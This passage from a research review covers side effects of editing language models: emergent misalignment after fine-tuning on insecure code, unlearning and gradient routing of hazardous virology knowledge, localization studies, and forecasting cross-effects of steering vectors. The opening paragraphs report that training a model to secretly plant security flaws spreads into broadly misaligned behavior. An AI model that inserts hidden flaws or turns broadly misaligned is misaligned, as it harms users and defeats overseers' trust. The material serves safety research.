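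Some of the spread may be a sensible inference from the examples. People who secretly put security flaws into someone else's program are probably more likely than others to cause harm elsewhere, and a model trained on human text may have learned that association. If so, the spread could result partly from the aim that the examples express, as with the link between beauty and kindness in descriptions of winter.

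*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a narrow solution is hard to find. The researchers varied the learning schedule to try to steer training toward a different solution. No strong run fit the narrow task equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning also moved activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, as a shared change would. These results support the explanation, but a search over schedules cannot show that no narrow solution exists.

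Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about related experiments, reports that the broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better. If so, broad misalignment is easier to reach and fits the training examples better.

The cause is still in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes explanations based on personas for relying on subjectively defined changes to a model's internal representations. It instead examines whether the spread would be surprising given the original model's measure of similarity between texts. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment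 from a general loss of ability. It therefore pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports abilities and refusals separately.

### Adaptation or separation?

One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments shows the two advantages of acting during training one at a time. They trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective.

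They then trained the model on web text for 32 steps and tried to reteach it biology from two hazardous documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on hazardous text. The retraining repaired the general damage but did not restore the hazardous knowledge equally well, probably because the earlier separation had put much of that knowledge in the deleted neurons.

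Separation works much less well when it begins after a model has learned the target knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable modules to such a model, then continued training with the rule from Selective Gradient Masking. The rule kept new target texts from changing the original modules, but it did not affect what those modules already knew. The original modules scored 68.4 percent on target knowledge, and two further techniques designed to move the knowledge out lowered the score only to 64.3 percent. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning did less damage in the more separated models, which also favors separation.

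For removing knowledge, most of the gain in selectivity seems to come from keeping the knowledge separate or never teaching it. Adaptation during training keeps the rest of the model working, but only in the respects that the training loss measures. In the insecure-code experiment, the loss measured only code, which left training free to reach its target by changing the model's general behavior.

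Researchers have also begun to apply separation to behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains a removable add-on to absorb unwanted behavior while the rest of the model learns the intended task. Its experiments include models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning, far larger than the Wikipedia models.

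## What predicts side effects

Someone editing a finished model can't choose how training arranged its knowledge, but may still be able to predict what an edit will disturb. The two most obvious clues predict less than one might expect: where the model stores the target knowledge, and how closely the direction of the change resembles the directions of other behaviors.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

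Causal tracing finds the layers whose activations restore the correct answer after noise has obscured the subject of the prompt. If those layers store the fact, they should be the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact separately, then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers, starting from the original model each time.

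The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there. Across the nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

In that comparison, ROME nearly always worked except in the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no better at predicting how far an edit spread to neighboring subjects.

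One explanation is that many layers could supply a fact, although only some do. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. Causal tracing shows where the model carries information, which may not be the best place to change it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed the uncertainty about where knowledge is stored by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion, on nine tenths of the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. They then trained only a random tenth of the MLP neurons' output vectors on the remaining questions, so everything the models learned from these questions was in those vectors. Finally, they tried to make the models unlearn it by changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

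Changing the right vectors gave no better balance between forgetting and retention than changing the wrong ones. With four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so it could have missed a small advantage. Lee and colleagues also tested three published methods for locating knowledge in a model trained in the usual way. Unlearning in the places these methods chose worked slightly worse than unlearning in random places.

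### Two more favorable results

Knowing where knowledge is stored may matter more for whether it comes back after removal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and used masked gradients to store each group's details in a separate, randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights they could train this way. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and the rest kept.

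One study measured how precisely unlearning methods find their targets by comparing their changes to individual weights. The score is the probability that a weight storing the forgotten details shows more sign of targeted change than a weight that does not, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. OracleGrad, which was given the location of the storing weights and changed only those, scored 0.915.

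The 0.515 was for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, which suppressed the email addresses fairly well despite its poor targeting. The model still reproduced 17.7 percent of their tokens, compared with 1.6 percent after OracleGrad, and both methods left the retained details intact. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and tried to extract the forgotten ones. They recovered fewer email addresses after OracleGrad than after any other method, but SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

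OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO, and the comparison did not include OracleGrad's objective applied to the wrong weights. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the objective rather than from which weights it changes. Lee and colleagues kept the objective fixed but did not test whether forgotten knowledge returned after further training.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for the location in a different way, using facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models with seven to nine billion weights. At every layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sport from the activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between about layers 2 and 8, which suggests that the MLP blocks there look up the fact. Later parts of the network extract it from the stream and turn it into an answer.

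The researchers then edited the models to stop naming basketball as the sport of basketball players, changing different parts of the network each time. The first two columns of results show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better.

| Part changed | Usual question | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
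| Chosen by a faster approximation to tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Causal tracing and its approximation measure each component's effect on the output, so they tend to identify the components that extract a stored fact. Editing those components can stop the model from giving the fact in response to one kind of prompt, but another kind, such as a multiple-choice question, may still elicit it.

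Retraining gave a similar result. After editing the sports of up to 64 athletes, Guo and colleagues retaught the models half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20 percent of those facts when the edit was in the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63 percent when it was in places chosen by causal tracing. Edits to the whole model or to randomly chosen parts also resisted retraining fairly well, so the clearest finding is that using misleading information about where to edit is worse than using none.

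These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues scattered both the right and the wrong vectors at random through the network, so both sets had similar access to the stream, whereas Guo and colleagues compared layers with different functions. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, although tracing a particular fact did not reveal which layer to choose. The benefits of good localization appeared mostly on multiple-choice questions and after retraining, and neither Hase's team nor Lee's tested these.

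The location of an edit is still a poor predictor of its side effects, though it can affect how thoroughly the edit removes knowledge. In the table, MMLU accuracy varies by less than two points, while multiple-choice accuracy on the removed facts varies by more than 70 points. Overlap between the target knowledge and other knowledge probably matters more, since the same unlearning methods did less damage in models trained to keep biology separate.

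### Measuring 67 behaviors against one another

Steering tests overlap more directly, because each behavior has its own vector and researchers can calculate how similar two vectors are. Ong and colleagues measured how steering one of 67 behaviors changes the others. The behaviors include empathy, humor, persistence in debugging and strictness in refusing requests. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights).

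The researchers computed each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, then checked that it reliably changed the behavior it targeted. In the two Gemma models, 52 vectors passed, and in Qwen, 47 did. The behaviors without a working vector stayed in the study as possible side effects.

A behavior can only show up where a prompt gives it an opportunity, so the 96 test prompts covered six situations, including coding, emotional support and requests that might be harmful. For each prompt, the models wrote four answers at each of five steering strengths, and the judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviors. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. The effect of steering behavior *i* on behavior *j* is then

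effect of i on j = (average slope) × (width of the usable range of strengths)

For example, if a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the usable range is 0.08 units wide, the effect is 0.4 points. These effects form a matrix with one row for each steered behavior and one column for each measured behavior. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

After correction for the number of tests, 33 to 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and a few exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9.

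Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control was small, but it suggests that just any large enough change probably wouldn't produce the same effects. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from each half of the prompts, the two versions ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

A single axis explained about 64 percent of the variance in each model. It ran from brief, punchy answers to answers full of examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions. Many steering vectors therefore partly control how much the model elaborates.

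The effects don't seem to arise mainly because the judge gives longer answers higher scores on many behaviors. In answers written without steering, the main pattern among the judge's scores explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variance, and answer length explained at most 19 percent of the effects. But the axis doesn't account for every effect, since about half of the significant ones remained mostly intact after the researchers removed it.

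### A comparison with breeding

Animal breeders also change one trait and find that others move with it. Cattle bred to emit less methane may grow differently, for instance. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* predicts such correlated responses with a formula from Falconer and Mackay's genetics textbook. If breeders select on trait *y*, the yearly change in trait *x* is

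r × (accuracy of selection) × (intensity of selection) × σₓ / (years per generation)

where *r* is the genetic correlation between the two traits and σₓ is the genetic standard deviation of *x*. In calculations for a fish-breeding program, *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* found that selecting only for growth changed the amount of feed per unit of growth more when this correlation was stronger.

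To predict how several traits will respond to selection, breeders use a matrix *G* with the traits' genetic variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The predicted response is *Gβ*, where the vector *β* gives the strength of selection on each trait. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies this formula to field mustard and divides each trait's response into a direct part, from selection on that trait, and an indirect part, from selection on the others.

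Suppose two traits have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 2. Selection with a strength of 0.5 on the first trait changes it by 2 and the second trait by 1. The same selection on the second trait changes it by 4.5 and the first by 1. The indirect change is 1 both times because *G* is symmetric, since the covariance between two traits is the same whichever comes first. If breeders select more intensely or accurately on one trait, the indirect changes can differ in size but not in sign. For example, if selecting for growth increases appetite, the formula implies that selecting for appetite also increases growth.

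Steering a model toward one behavior can increase a second behavior, even though steering toward the second decreases the first. This happened in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When the researchers analyzed two halves of the prompts separately, nearly all of these pairs had the same signs in both halves, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

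Steering toward behavior *i* can affect behavior *j* differently from how steering toward *j* affects *i*. Let *gⱼ* be the gradient of behavior *j*'s score, the direction in the activations that raises the score fastest. A small step along steering vector *vᵢ* changes that score by *gⱼ* · *vᵢ*, and a small step along *vⱼ* changes behavior *i*'s score by *gᵢ* · *vⱼ*. The two changes would be equal if each steering vector were the gradient of its own score. But researchers compute the vectors from differences between prompts, so the vectors need not match the gradients, and the two changes can even have opposite signs.

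The breeding matrix can also change, a limitation that may apply to steering. In *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, four generations of selection against a correlation between flower number and specific leaf area (leaf area per gram) turned the covariance from positive to negative in one line of plants. A second line, selected for the same purpose, kept a positive covariance. The steering matrices also varied between models. All three models had behaviors with unusually many side effects, but the behaviors differed, so an engineer can't safely use one model's matrix for another.

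### Why similarity between vectors is not enough

Engineers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine between two steering vectors. The cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for steering *A*'s effect on *B* as for steering *B*'s effect on *A*. Suppose steering *A* raises *B* by 0.4, while steering *B* lowers *A* by 0.2. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.1, which is off by 0.3 in both cases and has the wrong sign for the second. Any other symmetric measure has the same problem.

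Ong and colleagues tested several such measures on behaviors they had not used to fit the predictions. The plain cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the effects. The best alternative, which first rescaled the space so that normal activations varied about equally in every direction, explained 23 percent in one model. In Qwen, the plain cosine worked better than the rescaled one, so an engineer could not have known which to use without first measuring the side effects.

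Asymmetry cannot explain all of this failure. It limits every symmetric measure, but Ong and colleagues' figures suggest that a perfect symmetric measure could still have explained roughly half of the variation, so cosine similarity must also miss much of the symmetric part.

A low cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal vector is not evidence that steering is safe. Engineers commonly use it as a safety check, assuming that a vector with low similarity won't affect refusals, but higher similarity did not go with a larger measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

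### Forecasting from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' own forecasting method treats the steered behavior and the affected one differently. It needs a steering vector for the first but only a way to recognize the second. The researchers collect 1,288 to 2,039 answers that the model wrote without steering, have the judge score them, and record the activations at two layers. One is the layer where they would add the steering vector, and the other is four or five layers later. The method then has three steps:

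1. For each behavior *j*, fit a linear probe *rⱼ* that predicts the judge's score from the activations at the later layer.
2. Fit a matrix *W*, called the propagation map, that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one.
3. To forecast what steering behavior *i* will do to behavior *j*, use the map to carry the steering vector forward, then apply the probe: forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

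A positive result means that steering should strengthen behavior *j*, and a negative one means that it should weaken it.

Suppose that *W* leaves vectors unchanged and that the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for admitting uncertainty. The cosine between them is zero, which suggests no side effects. But if the probes are (1, −0.3) for thoroughness and (0.4, 1) for uncertainty, the forecast is that steering toward thoroughness raises uncertainty by 0.4, while steering toward uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.3. The two forecasts can differ because the vector used to cause a behavior is separate from the one used to recognize it.

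The researchers tested the method on steered behaviors whose effects they had held out. They included only affected behaviors that the probes could detect reliably in ordinary text, between 37 and 46 of the 67. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
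| Rescaled cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Steer first, then apply the probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copy the most similar steered behavior | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The full method predicts side effects better than both kinds of cosine similarity in all three models, but its correlation is below 0.4, which leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Even with measurement noise, a correlation of at least 0.83 was possible. The probes seem to be the main weakness, since applying them to the real change in activations after steering the model gave similar results. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar behavior worked better than any forecast, but it requires an existing matrix of measured side effects.

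The forecasts were more useful for the direction of a side effect than for its size. Among the 10 percent of effects that Ong and colleagues' method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right for 68 percent in Gemma-3-4B, 78 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 percent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time.

The plain cosine did nearly as well by this measure. Of the effects it flagged, 66, 75 and 67 percent were right, and none of the three differences was statistically clear. The stronger arguments for the new method are that it gives better rankings and covers behaviors that have no working steering vector.

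The effects the forecast flagged also included only about a fifth of the largest actual effects. An effect's size depends mostly on which behavior is affected, because some behaviors shift easily no matter what the engineer steers. Averaging each behavior's past shifts identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but this too requires a measured matrix.

All three models are small by current standards. The experiments cover only steering, so they don't show whether similar forecasts would work for edits to weights. The scores also depend on an AI judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers much as the first did, but the two could share mistakes. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement between the researcher and the judge met the standard set in advance for only four of them.

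The forecasts are also limited to a fixed list of behaviors. The list omits, for example, solving mathematics problems correctly, which steering made models worse at in Raj's experiments. An engineer can add a behavior by having a judge score ordinary answers for it and fitting a probe. A forecast can help an engineer decide what to test first, but a behavior it doesn't flag still needs testing if a change in that behavior would be harmful.
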